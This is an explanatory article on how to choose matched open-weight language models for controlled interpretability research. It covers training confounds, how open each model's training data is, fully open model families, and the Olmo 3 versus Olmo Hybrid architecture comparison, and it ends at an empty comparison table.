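# Choosing matched open models for controlled interpretability comparisons

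## What makes two language models a matched pair?

Two language models are a matched pair if they differ in one factor and are otherwise as similar as possible. Such pairs are useful in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Researchers can examine a model's parameters, or weights, which are fixed after training, and its activations, which the model computes anew for each piece of text. Most outside researchers work on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Some of their studies describe a single model, while others try to attribute a behavior to a design feature such as the architecture or the training data. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) includes this kind of attribution as an aim in its definition of interpretability. Attribution requires a comparison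 between models, ideally a matched pair.

Suppose a researcher is studying a reasoning model, which is a model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Partway through a problem, the model often writes "Wait" and tries another approach, which is known as backtracking. The researcher finds a direction in activation space that causes backtracking when she adds it to the model's activations. She wants to know whether reasoning training created that direction.

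A reasoning model alone cannot show whether training created a direction in its activations or the base model already had it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, the model DeepSeek trained further to make it. Llama-3.1-8B is a base model, meaning it was trained only to predict text, and it is also open to download. Ward and colleagues ran both models over the same reasoning traces and, in each, subtracted the overall average activation from the average at positions roughly ten tokens before a backtrack. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack about as reliably as adding its own, and the two directions were similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical). Neither direction made the base model backtrack.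 So training seems to have left the direction more or less in place and changed how the rest of the network uses it. Someone who studied only the reasoning model could easily have concluded that training created the direction. Ward and colleagues tested one reasoning model, and they offer the result as an existence proof.

An arbitrary second model would not have helped. Suppose the researcher had picked a non-reasoning model of the same size from another company and found no such direction in it. The two models would also differ in training text, architecture and how they split text into tokens, and any of these could explain why the direction was missing. A confound is a second difference that could explain a result credited to the first, and two arbitrarily chosen models have many of them.

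### How a model is made, and what the tools read

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the full sequence of training stages for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, largely web text and scientific PDFs. Midtraining continues on a smaller, selected mix of 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering. Long-context extension then adds 50 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model, or 100 billion for the 32-billion-parameter model, so that they can handle inputs of up to 65,000 tokens. The result is the base model, which has already been trained on some reasoning examples because the developers deliberately included worked thinking traces in the midtraining mix.

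Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that pass a program's check. Any of these counts as reasoning training when the aim is to make the model write a long chain of thought before it answers. Olmo 3 branches during post-training. The Think and Instruct models both go through SFT, DPO and RLVR, on different data, while the RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to RLVR. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at any point in training.

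Language models are usually transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads in each layer move information from earlier positions to the current one. Most interpretability tools work on the residual stream. A probe is a simple classifier that detects some property from the activations. A lens turns an activation from the middle of the network into words; the Jacobian lens does this using the average effect of a middle layer on the final layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a few active features from a large dictionary, and a crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once so that they share one dictionary. Steering means adding a vector to the activations to see what changes, as Ward and colleagues did.

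### What has to match

Training begins from random numbers, and it matters which ones. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured this indirectly. They fine-tuned a "teacher" model to favor some animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" on the numbers. Students tend to pick up the preference although the numbers never mention animals. With small Pythia models as both teacher and student, the effect fell off as the two shared less:

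| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control run | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The ordering is less clear in the OLMo models, where pairs with the same corpus and different starting weights did slightly better than pairs with the same starting weights and different corpora. Still, two networks with different starting weights may store the same information along different directions, so a probe trained on one can fail on the other for reasons unrelated to the factor under study.

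Matched models should share a training corpus, since a model trained on little Turkish will look different on Turkish. They should also share the order of that corpus, which is easier to overlook. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six similar sets of facts, one set after another. A linear probe could then tell names in the first set from names in the last with about 90% accuracy, even for names it had not been trained on. After thirty more passes over all six sets shuffled together, its accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for chance. This result comes from fine-tuning, and the effect may be weaker over a whole pretraining run. But midtraining deliberately puts mathematics and code late, so a probe that seems to detect mathematics might partly be detecting how recently the model was trained on it.

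A matched pair should also have similar token budgets, meaning the amount of text each model was trained on. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that after instruction tuning, OLMo-1B did over 2% worse on several benchmarks when it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the parameters becoming more sensitive to any later change as pretraining continues. If they are right, the same reasoning training can disturb one model more than another, and the extra disturbance will look like an effect of whatever else differs between them.

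An experiment that varies the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, cannot hold everything else fixed. If one model reads "dogs" as a single token and another as "dog" plus "s", their residual streams do not line up position by position. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, consider it hopeless to isolate the tokenizer by comparing Qwen 3 with Llama 3, so they trained 14 models with the same architecture, the same data mix and a common initialization, changing only the tokenizer. Even then, the models trained on different amounts of text, because 100 billion tokens came to about 100 gigabytes for the byte-level tokenizer and 471 gigabytes for Gemma 2's. They matched the number of tokens rather than the amount of text because they considered different numbers of training steps a worse confound.

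Parameter counts should match because larger models do better at nearly everything, which creates correlations between otherwise unrelated things. Equal counts are not enough, though, because models with the same count can still differ in width (vector length) and depth (number of layers). *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) treats its own comparison at equal parameter count as a test of whole configurations, and recommends reporting stored parameters, training exposure and inference compute separately. Depth also affects which layers to compare. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), small transformers of various depths appeared to spread the same computation across all their layers. This suggests that layer 12 of a 24-layer model corresponds more closely to layer 16 of a 32-layer model than to layer 12.

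The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, is easy to overlook when matching models. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the same GPT-2 architecture on the same data with Adam and with Muon, then compared the effective rank of the hidden states, which is roughly the number of directions the activations use. It is defined as exp(−Σ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ), where *q*ᵢ is direction *i*'s share of the total squared singular values. Averaged over layers, the effective rank was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. SAEs fitted to the two models would therefore be trained on activations that differ in effective rank, even though the models share an architecture. The learning rate and its schedule were tuned separately for each optimizer, which is fair to both but means that the difference can't be attributed to the update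 rule alone.

Context extension matters most for attention heads. Some heads, known as retrieval heads, copy a needed token from far back in the text. How well they do this may depend on the model's position settings, particularly the base of the rotary position embedding (RoPE), a constant that controls how fast position signals rotate with distance. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) therefore uses four models of similar scale that span different kinds of attention and RoPE bases. If only one model in a pair has gone through long-context extension, the pair could show a change in these heads that is unrelated to reasoning.

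Post-training data can differ in unintended ways. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was trained on text written by another model, R1, and might have learned more from it than reasoning. Tang and colleagues found that preferences could pass between small base models through numbers alone, even between Pythia and OLMo, though the effect was weak. A good control would be another copy of the same base model fine-tuned on short answers from R1, but few such controls exist.

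Chat models also use a template, a set of special tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Base models usually have none. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), 40% of the crosscoder features that appeared only in the chat model fired mainly on template tokens. This partly reflects a real difference between the models, since much of the chat model's distinctive behavior seems to arise at those positions. But a comparison that gives one model the template and the other plain text will also turn up "new" features that reflect the input format.

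Numerical precision changes what reasoning models write. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models under 12 combinations of graphics card, card count and batch size, always taking the most probable next token, which ought to give the same text every time. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one distilled reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9%, and response lengths differed by up to 9,000 tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic, the variation in accuracy nearly disappeared. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) traces the divergence between BF16 and another 16-bit format to rounding, after ruling out the choice of low-level software routines. A practical solution is to use one format for both models and, where possible, to feed both the same fixed text, as Ward and colleagues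 did, because otherwise the researcher may be comparing activations on different texts.

### Three degrees of matching

No pair matches in every respect. The closest are two checkpoints on one training path, such as Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it. They have the same pretraining, tokenizer and shape because one was made by training the other further, so Ward and colleagues could take a vector from one and add it to the other without translating it. The two models still differ by everything that happened between the checkpoints, which may include several training stages and a new chat template. Such pairs suit questions about training but are mostly useless for questions about architecture, which normally stays the same along the path.

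To get a matched pair that differs in architecture, two models have to be trained separately on nearly the same recipe. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) did this on a small scale, with a Pythia transformer of 160 million parameters, a Mamba model of 130 million and an RWKV model of 169 million. Mamba and RWKV are recurrent designs, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at each earlier token. All three models were trained on the same web corpus for 4,000 steps, in batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, though their sizes differ by as much as 30%. Olmo Hybrid, which mixes attention layers with recurrent ones, is a similar match for Olmo 3 at 7 billion parameters. Other hybrids are much looser matches. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), Nemotron-H was trained on 2.5 times as many tokens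 as Olmo Hybrid, and RecurrentGemma on a third as many.

The most loosely matched pairs, such as OPT-6.7B and BLOOM-7.1B, are similar only in size. On a 0-to-1 measure of how much a model's representations of different languages mix, OPT scores 0.15 and BLOOM 0.40. OPT was trained on 180 billion mostly English tokens and BLOOM on 350 billion tokens in 46 languages, so the gap is not evidence about architecture. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) report these scores in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, which covers 21 base models. They warn that family membership confounds architecture with training data. To control for this, they repeated each significance test while shuffling scores only within families, so that differences between families could not create a correlation. Only one of the four measures they compared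 still correlated with performance across languages after this and the other controls.

### Choosing models to estimate an effect

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) examines which factors determine how well a model solves the same school mathematics problems in 15 languages. It selects models for what comparing them could reveal about those factors, whereas many studies choose models by popularity or benchmark rank. The study covers behavior rather than internals, but the same reasoning applies to choosing models for interpretability comparisons.

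One study arranged open-weight models in a grid of family by size. The researchers argue that architecture, tokenizer and pretraining mix stay fixed within a family, so differences between its sizes estimate the effect of scale. They therefore favored families with a wide range of sizes. They added Olmo 3 Think, Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and Granite 3.2 to estimate the effect of reasoning, and EuroLLM, Apertus and two generations of Olmo because their pretraining data is open to inspection. They say they were not aiming for the best-performing models. The analysis covers 35 models in nine families, counting each generation of Qwen or Olmo as its own family.

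Reasoning raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.67, which about doubles the odds. After allowing for size and reasoning, the log-odds varied between families with a standard deviation of 1.31, and a difference of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by nearly four. Without the grid, comparing a reasoning model from one family with a plain model from another could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of reasoning.

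The design does not perfectly match the models within a row, since the larger Olmo 3 had twice the long-context extension of the smaller. Eleven of the models ran twice, with thinking switched on and off. This matches the weights exactly, but it measures the effect of using a chain of thought at answer time, not the effect of the training that taught the model to write one. Apertus, with 40% English pretraining data, did better outside English than in it, while the mostly English Olmo 2 did far worse outside English. Enevoldsen and colleagues do not attribute this difference to the language mix, because family, post-training recipe and recency vary along with it.

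### The list of differences

A researcher can keep a list of every known difference between the two models. It is best to fill in the list before looking inside either model, before there are results that could bias it. If nobody outside the developer knows the answer, the entry should read "unknown". The training corpus entry will be "unknown" for most open-weight models, which is the main reason to prefer models with published training data.

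The list needs a column for evidence, because claimed matches can be wrong. The PolyPythia suite includes models released as having different starting weights but the same data order. Tang and colleagues found that the starting weights had not come from different random seeds, and had to train replacement models.

| Item | Model A | Model B | Evidence for the entry | Could it explain the result? |
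|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | | | | |
| Corpus and its order | | | | |
| Token budget, by stage | | | | |
| Tokenizer | | | | |
| Parameter count | | | | |
| Width and depth | | | | |
| Optimizer and schedule | | | | |
| Context extension and position settings | | | | |
| Post-training data and its source | | | | |
| Chat template | | | | |
| Numerical precision | | | | |

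## What does published training data add to open weights?

An "unknown" in the corpus row of the list of differences invalidates some comparisons but does not affect others. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* sorts research questions by how much a researcher must know about a model to trust the answer.

It first identifies three problems with closed models, which people can use only through a chat window or a programming interface. Developers keep updating these models, so earlier results may not hold. On one test of recognizing prime numbers, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. Chat products also surround the language model with hidden instructions, filters and search tools, so an outsider can't tell which part produced a behavior. Finally, users get little besides text. A researcher testing whether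 a model's predictions respect basic physics could give it a story about a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something, then check whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". She would need the model's probabilities for words of her choosing, which closed products don't provide.

Downloading the weights solves all three problems. The paper concludes that a closed model is enough to show that something is possible, or to produce an answer that people can check, such as a mathematical proof. Evaluating and comparing models reliably requires open weights, at least with closed products as they are now. Studying a model's internals always requires open weights, but they are only "sometimes" enough.

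The paper isn't entirely consistent about when open weights are enough. Its summary table lists them as sufficient for comparing models and for interpretability research based on behavior. But the checklist in its appendix requires anyone who claims that a design feature affects behavior to know enough about the model, including its training data, to rule out a confound. The checklist is the better guide for matched pairs. A researcher with only the weights can establish that model A backtracks more often than model B, but if she attributes this to A's different architecture, she could be wrong because the cause might be a difference in training data.

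### When weights are enough

The checklist is stricter than necessary in one common case, when one of the compared models descends from the other. Ward and colleagues worked with Llama-3.1-8B, and nobody outside Meta knows exactly what text it was trained on. This doesn't affect their main result, that the backtracking direction was present before DeepSeek's training. Their reasoning model descends from Llama, so both models share Meta's training corpus, and its contents cannot explain a difference between them.

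The same is true of most interventions on a single network. If adding a vector makes a model backtrack, that finding holds whatever data the model was trained on. Much interpretability research consists of claims like this, and a researcher who makes them can pick the model that suits her best without worrying about its training data.

Published training data can help a researcher investigate where a model's backtracking direction came from. Llama's pretraining text may have included worked solutions in which someone writes "Wait" and starts again, or ordinary prose may contain enough second thoughts to produce the same direction, but she can only guess. With Olmo 3, she could search the midtraining mix for the thinking traces that its developers included, then look for the direction in checkpoints from before and after that stage.

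Nearly every comparison of architectures requires models that were pretrained separately. If their training data is unknown, researchers can't rule it out as the cause of a difference between them. When two models share part of their training, comparing them controls only for that part. To claim which of DeepSeek's fine-tuning examples changed the use of the direction, researchers would need those examples.

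### Description, pool, mix and order

Developers who say they have published their training data may mean that they described the data, released the pool of documents they drew on, released the exact mix they used, or recorded the order in which they trained the model on it.

A description gives coarse information about a corpus, such as whether it is mostly English or how much of it is code. That would be enough to reject OPT and BLOOM as a matched pair. But descriptions don't reliably improve from one release to the next. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 releases from 17 model families on 24 yes-or-no criteria about pretraining. In 24 comparisons between a release and the next one in its family, the score fell 11 times and rose six times. The report on the first Llama listed its data sources and the share of each, whereas later Llama reports give broad descriptions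 or shares by category. Filling in the corpus row for a new model from its predecessor's report is therefore unsafe unless the developer has said that the data stayed the same.

Ettinger and colleagues released the pool of cleaned source text, 9 trillion tokens in all, from which they drew Olmo 3's pretraining mix of about 6 trillion. A researcher can use the pool to check whether a text could have been in training. If a passage is missing from the pool, the model didn't see it during pretraining, though it may have seen a paraphrase. Finding the passage there doesn't show that the model saw it, because the mix leaves out at least a third of the pool. The midtraining pool is nearly useless as evidence that the model saw a passage, since it holds 2 trillion tokens and the midtraining mix only 100 billion.

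A researcher needs the exact training mix to find out whether a text was in training or how often a fact occurred. Counts from the pool it was drawn from can be badly off because developers repeat the documents they consider best. If a probe can recover people's birthplaces from the activations of one model in a matched pair but not the other, the models may store facts differently, or the birthplaces may have hardly ever appeared in the second model's training data. Searching both mixes would help distinguish these explanations, although a search for exact wording will miss some mentions.

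The order of the data shows what a model had read by a given checkpoint and whether two models saw the same batches. The larger Olmo 3 stopped pretraining after 5.5 trillion tokens, short of the full mix, so a count over the whole mix may include text the model never read. Models trained on the same data can also see it in different orders. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes four that were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe, but in two different orders. The 3.7B and 36B models saw the same batches at every step, as did the 7B and 32B models. The report's main comparison of a dense model with a sparse one is between the 32B and the 36B, which saw the data in different orders.

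Training logs can also show smaller differences between the models. When a run became unstable, the K2-Horizon engineers sometimes resumed training from a much earlier checkpoint. They did this 43 times for the 7B model and once for the 3.7B.

Releasing the data doesn't guarantee a good description of it. In Islam and Zaman's audit, the 14 releases with substantial access to data and code averaged 16.1 points out of 24, compared with 5.2 for the 27 open-weight releases. Part of that gap comes from the grouping itself, which was based on access to data and code. But none of the 14 gave a full breakdown of the data by language, while two of the open-weight releases did. No release in either group met the criterion on overlap between training data and test sets. Researchers who want to know whether their test questions were in the corpus will have to search for them themselves, which they can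 do only if the developer has released the text.

### The fully open families in December 2026

A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code, and usually with checkpoints from during training. Researchers now have some choice of such models. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the second generation of a Swiss model family, which now accepts images and audio as well as text. AMD's *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) covers a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. On November 30, 2026, Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, announced Olmicro, a set of five small hybrid models meant to do for current designs what Pythia did for those of 2023.

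| Family | Sizes | Released for base training | Released for post-training | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | Pools, exact mixes, checkpoints from every stage, code, logs | Datasets for SFT, DPO and RLVR, checkpoints, code | Think at both sizes; RL-Zero at 7B |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8B, 70B | List of downloadable datasets with versions, checkpoints, code | SFT mix, preference pairs, a checkpoint for each stage | Thinking mode, switched on in the chat template |
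| K2-Horizon | Six, from 0.9B to 375B | 21.6 TB of pretraining text, checkpoints, logs, code; for midtraining data, only the programs that produce it | Checkpoints, code, programs that produce the data | Reasoning is part of the standard training |
| K2-V2 | 70B | Data, checkpoints, code | Instruct model | The Instruct model reasons |
| Instella-MoE | 16B, of which 2.8B active | Data mixtures, checkpoints from every stage, code | Checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | Think |
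| SmolLM3 | 3B | Public datasets and their proportions, checkpoints, code | Datasets and recipe | Switchable thinking mode |
| Marin | 8B, 32B | Data, code, detailed training diaries | Instruct model at 8B | None known |
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | Data in its exact order, checkpoints, code | None | None |
| Olmicro | Five, from 275M to 2.7B | Checkpoints, code, logs; the announcement does not list data | None announced | None announced |

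NVIDIA's Nemotron family falls between models with only open weights and models with fully published training data. NVIDIA has published large datasets that other groups train on, including the web corpus Nemotron-CC-HQ. But publishing some of a model's training data is less than publishing the exact mix, and *K2-Horizon* groups Nemotron 3 Ultra with the open-weight models. A researcher who wants to use a Nemotron model should check how much of that model's data is public.

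The other families' data releases are worth checking too. When the K2-Horizon models came out on September 3, 2026, news reports such as CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* listed training data among the released material. A day later, Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, found that the promised data was still missing. By November the pretraining text was listed for download. For midtraining and post-training, though, the developers offer the programs that generated the data. Rerunning these programs would normally produce new text of the same kind, so outsiders can study how the data was made but can't check whether it included a particular example. The term "mixture" also varies in meaning, referring to the actual tokens for Olmo 3 but, it seems, to a table of datasets and their proportions for Instella-MoE.

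Olmo 3 is the safest choice for a question that runs from pretraining through to reasoning, because it has data and checkpoints for every stage at both sizes. Apertus 1.5 comes close, but its thinking mode is a setting on a single model, so the only separate non-thinking models to compare it with are its own earlier checkpoints. The 8B and 70B models also went through different amounts of continued pretraining (about 4 trillion and 2 trillion tokens), which weakens comparisons between the two sizes. Pythia has the widest range of sizes trained on one corpus, but it has no reasoning version. Four of the K2-Horizon models, from 3.7B to 36B, also share a corpus. K2-Horizon is hard to use for studying the origins of reasoning, because the developers put reasoning data and records of AI agents at work into midtraining, where outsiders can't search for them.

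### Measuring the effect of the corpus

Published data lets a researcher describe how two corpora differ, but measuring how much the difference matters requires models that differ only in their corpus. Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01*, trained such a set for LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open datasets. The models come in four sizes (0.13, 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters) and three token budgets (50 billion, 300 billion and 1 trillion), though not in every combination. They trained all four sizes on each of eight corpora: C4, the Pile, SlimPajama, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-baseline, Nemotron-CC-HQ, the English part of HPLT 2.0 and the multilingual CommonCorpus. They used the same tokenizer, architecture and training procedure throughout. They tuned the procedure on C4 and FineWeb-Edu, which might have given those two corpora a small advantage, but neither performed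 best.

At 300 billion training tokens, the leading corpora kept their ranking across all four model sizes, and the gaps between corpora grew with model size. Nezhurina and colleagues trained models on the best three for 1 trillion tokens. The scores below are for the 1.7-billion-parameter models. The last column averages nine of the eleven tests, leaving out MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

| Corpus | Average of 11 tests | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | LAMBADA | Average of the other nine |
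|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| DCLM-baseline | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The corpus matters. Changing it from FineWeb-Edu to Nemotron-CC-HQ raised the average by about 10 points, whereas increasing the amount of FineWeb-Edu from 300 billion tokens to 1 trillion raised it by about one.

But most of Nemotron's lead comes from MMLU and CommonsenseQA, both multiple-choice tests on which the other two models did no better than guessing. Without those two tests, its lead over DCLM shrinks from about 8 points to 3, and DCLM scores higher on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the MMLU result to the large amount of synthetic text in Nemotron-CC-HQ, much of it written like instructions and answers, which they think taught the model to handle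 multiple-choice questions. The CommonsenseQA scores fit the same explanation.

Suppose a researcher fits a probe for "knows the answer" on MMLU questions, and it works on the Nemotron model but not on the DCLM model. She could easily conclude that the DCLM model lacks the knowledge or stores it differently, when it may only have seen too few questions in that format during training.

The open-sci-ref models can also help estimate how much a difference in corpus affects a measurement. Suppose a researcher finds a difference in effective rank between a hybrid model and a transformer whose corpora don't quite match. She can measure how much effective rank varies among the open-sci-ref models trained on different corpora. If her difference is smaller than that spread, she can't attribute it to the architecture. If it is several times larger, the corpus becomes a less likely explanation. The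 comparison is rough, because the spread includes some ordinary variation between training runs. It is also probably too lenient for larger models. On the benchmarks, the differences between corpora grew with model size, and if the same is true of effective rank, the spread at 1.7 billion parameters will understate the spread at 7 billion. Since these are all base models, they can't be used to estimate the effect of differences in post-training data.

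Nezhurina and colleagues also trained versions with different context lengths, up to 16,384 tokens, and found no difference in average benchmark performance. These versions are useful for checking whether context length confounds a comparison, although their position settings changed along with the context length.

The study's comparisons with other developers' models are less careful. EuroLLM-1.7B, trained on 4 trillion multilingual tokens, scores 0.52 on average, below the model trained on 300 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu (0.55). The study takes this as evidence that mixing languages reduces performance. But EuroLLM also had a different developer and training recipe, so the comparison lacks the control that makes the rest of the study valuable. The study also reports that its Nemotron model beats EuroLLM on MMLU questions in several languages, which may again be partly due to practice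 with multiple-choice questions.

### Data written by other models

A fully public corpus can still have unknown origins. Olmo 3's post-training data includes text written by Qwen3 and GPT-4.1, whose own training data is unknown outside Alibaba and OpenAI. argmin's *Open and Shut*, a newsletter post that praises Olmo as an open model, points out that its developers also used Qwen to produce some of the mathematics data for the later stages of training. The post asks whether a model still counts as fully open if a closed-corpus model wrote part of its data. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 wrote most of K2-Horizon's supervised fine-tuning data, and about 10 trillion tokens of its pretraining data are also synthetic.

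A researcher can answer many questions about training text without knowing who wrote it. For example, she can count how often "Wait" occurs in Olmo 3's reasoning examples. Authorship matters when she wants to know why the examples had some effect. If Olmo 3 Think has a feature that Olmo 3 Base lacks, practice in reasoning may have produced it, or the model may have picked up an unrelated habit from the teacher models that wrote the examples. Reading the examples might not tell her which, because a student model can pick up its teacher's favorite animal from lists of numbers, as it did in Tang and colleagues' experiments on Pythia.

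Shared teachers also make model families less independent than they look. If Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 have the same feature, Olmo 3 may have learned it from Qwen's output. The list of differences should therefore name the model that wrote each post-training dataset, even where the two models used the same one.

### Weaker models

The other objection to fully open models is that they are less capable, so findings about them may not carry over to the models people most want to understand. Xu and colleagues wrote as recently as October 2026 that fully open models trail their open-weight peers. The gap depends on the task. Ettinger and colleagues compared Olmo 3.1 Think 32B with Qwen 3 32B, which was trained on about six times as many tokens. Olmo scored higher on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest (78.1% against 70.9%) but lower on the science questions of GPQA (57.5% against 67.3%) and the logic puzzles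 of ZebraLogic (80.1% against 88.3%). So a study of how models do competition mathematics loses little by using Olmo 3, but a study of scientific knowledge might lose more.

*K2-Horizon* has since weakened the objection. Its largest model came first or second on most agentic and coding benchmarks against four open-weight models from around the same time (GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling), but was further behind on expert-level science. The comparison left out Kimi K3, one of the models that wrote its fine-tuning data. The largest model is also hard to study because its weights take up 758 GB, so even computing its activations requires a server with many graphics cards. The 7B model is much more practical, and it beats open-weight models of similar size on most of the benchmarks its developers used.

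Apart from differences in capability, a result might fail to carry over because developers who publish their data often select it differently from those who don't. The Apertus team removes personal information and leaves out restrictively licensed text. It also excludes websites whose owners have asked not to be included, even from copies collected before the request. During training, the team discouraged the first Apertus models from memorizing text word for word, and Apertus 1.5 builds on those models. A researcher could use the published data to count how often a passage occurs and then test how well Apertus recites it. The relationship between the two would probably be weaker than in a model whose developers didn't discourage memorization, even if Apertus were more capable.

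## Which open pairs differ mainly in architecture?

Matched pairs that differ in architecture are rare because each requires a second pretraining run, which costs about as much as the first. But the need for them is growing. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* counts Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4 among recent hybrids. Most interpretability results come from pure transformers, and it isn't obvious which of those results carry over to hybrids.

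The closest large pair is Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B, both from Ai2. *Olmo Hybrid* calls the comparison "largely clean" and lists most of the exceptions in an appendix.

### Sliding windows and recurrent memory

Each attention head in Olmo 3 averages value vectors from earlier tokens, giving more weight to tokens whose key vectors better match the current token's query vector. With full attention, a head can use every earlier token, while sliding-window attention limits it to the most recent ones. Ettinger and colleagues used a 4,096-token sliding window in three of every four layers and gave the last layer full attention. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B has 24 sliding-window layers and 8 full-attention layers.

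*Mistral 7B* (2023) explains that information can travel further than one window, because each layer can carry it forward by up to *W* tokens, the window size, and *k* layers can carry it up to *k* × *W* tokens. A fact from 10,000 tokens back could therefore reach the current token through three of Olmo 3's sliding-window layers, without the full-attention layers.

If a prompt is shorter than 4,096 tokens, the window covers all of it, and Olmo 3 7B behaves much like an ordinary transformer. Many interpretability experiments use prompts of a few dozen tokens, so researchers can use the Olmo pair to compare attention with recurrence. On texts longer than 4,096 tokens, a difference between the two models could also come from Olmo 3's limited windows.

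Olmo Hybrid has Gated DeltaNet layers in place of the 24 sliding-window layers. It has eight blocks, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer, so the full-attention layers are at the same depths in both models.

A Gated DeltaNet head doesn't keep its earlier keys and values. It keeps a matrix *S* of fixed size, called the state, and updates it at every token *t*. *Olmo Hybrid* gives the update as:

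*S*ₜ = αₜ *S*ₜ₋₁ (*I* − 2βₜ *k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ) + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ

*y*ₜ = *S*ₜ*q*ₜ

Here *k*ₜ, *v*ₜ and *q*ₜ are the key, value and query, *y*ₜ is the head's output and *I* is the identity matrix. The key has length 1. The head computes new values of αₜ and βₜ, both between 0 and 1, for each token.

The state works like a memory that stores values under keys, and multiplying it by a key returns roughly what it holds under that key. At each token, the head takes four steps:

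1. It fades the whole memory by the factor αₜ.
2. It multiplies whatever the memory holds under the current key by 1 − 2βₜ. If βₜ is ¼, this halves the old content. If βₜ is ½, it erases the content, and as βₜ approaches 1, it reverses the content's sign.
3. It adds the new value under the current key.
4. It reads the memory with the query.

The code is a better guide than the printed equation for reconstructing the state. The Hugging Face (2026) implementation passes the doubled β to a standard delta-rule routine, which also scales the new value by it.

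The sign reversal is the reason for the factor of 2. Suppose a memory has two slots and the key is (1, −1)/√2. With β at 1, the second step replaces the contents of both slots with their average if there is no doubling, and swaps them if there is. A layer that can swap can follow a shell game, in which someone repeatedly swaps cups and then asks where the ball is. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth can't do this for arbitrarily long games. A purely recurrent network, by contrast, can't hold every item of an ever-longer list, because its state has a fixed size.

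*Olmo Hybrid* tests this with four-layer models trained on short pieces of code. The scores below are from the hardest setting and the best training run for each architecture:

| Task | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet only | Hybrid | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow 128 updates to five variables | 23% | 100% | 100% | about 20% |
| Look up one of 128 bits | 96% | 68% | 100% | 50% |
| Follow 128 swaps, then look up a bit | 54% | 64% | 100% | 50% |

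These results suggest that if the 7B Olmo Hybrid tracks variables in a program, some of its Gated DeltaNet heads may have β close to 1 wherever the program swaps two variables. But the model may hardly use this ability. Among the paper's 1B-parameter language models, a hybrid without the doubled β predicted text just as well as one with it (0.667 against 0.669 bits per byte; lower is better).

### The list of differences

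| Item | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B | Claims it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
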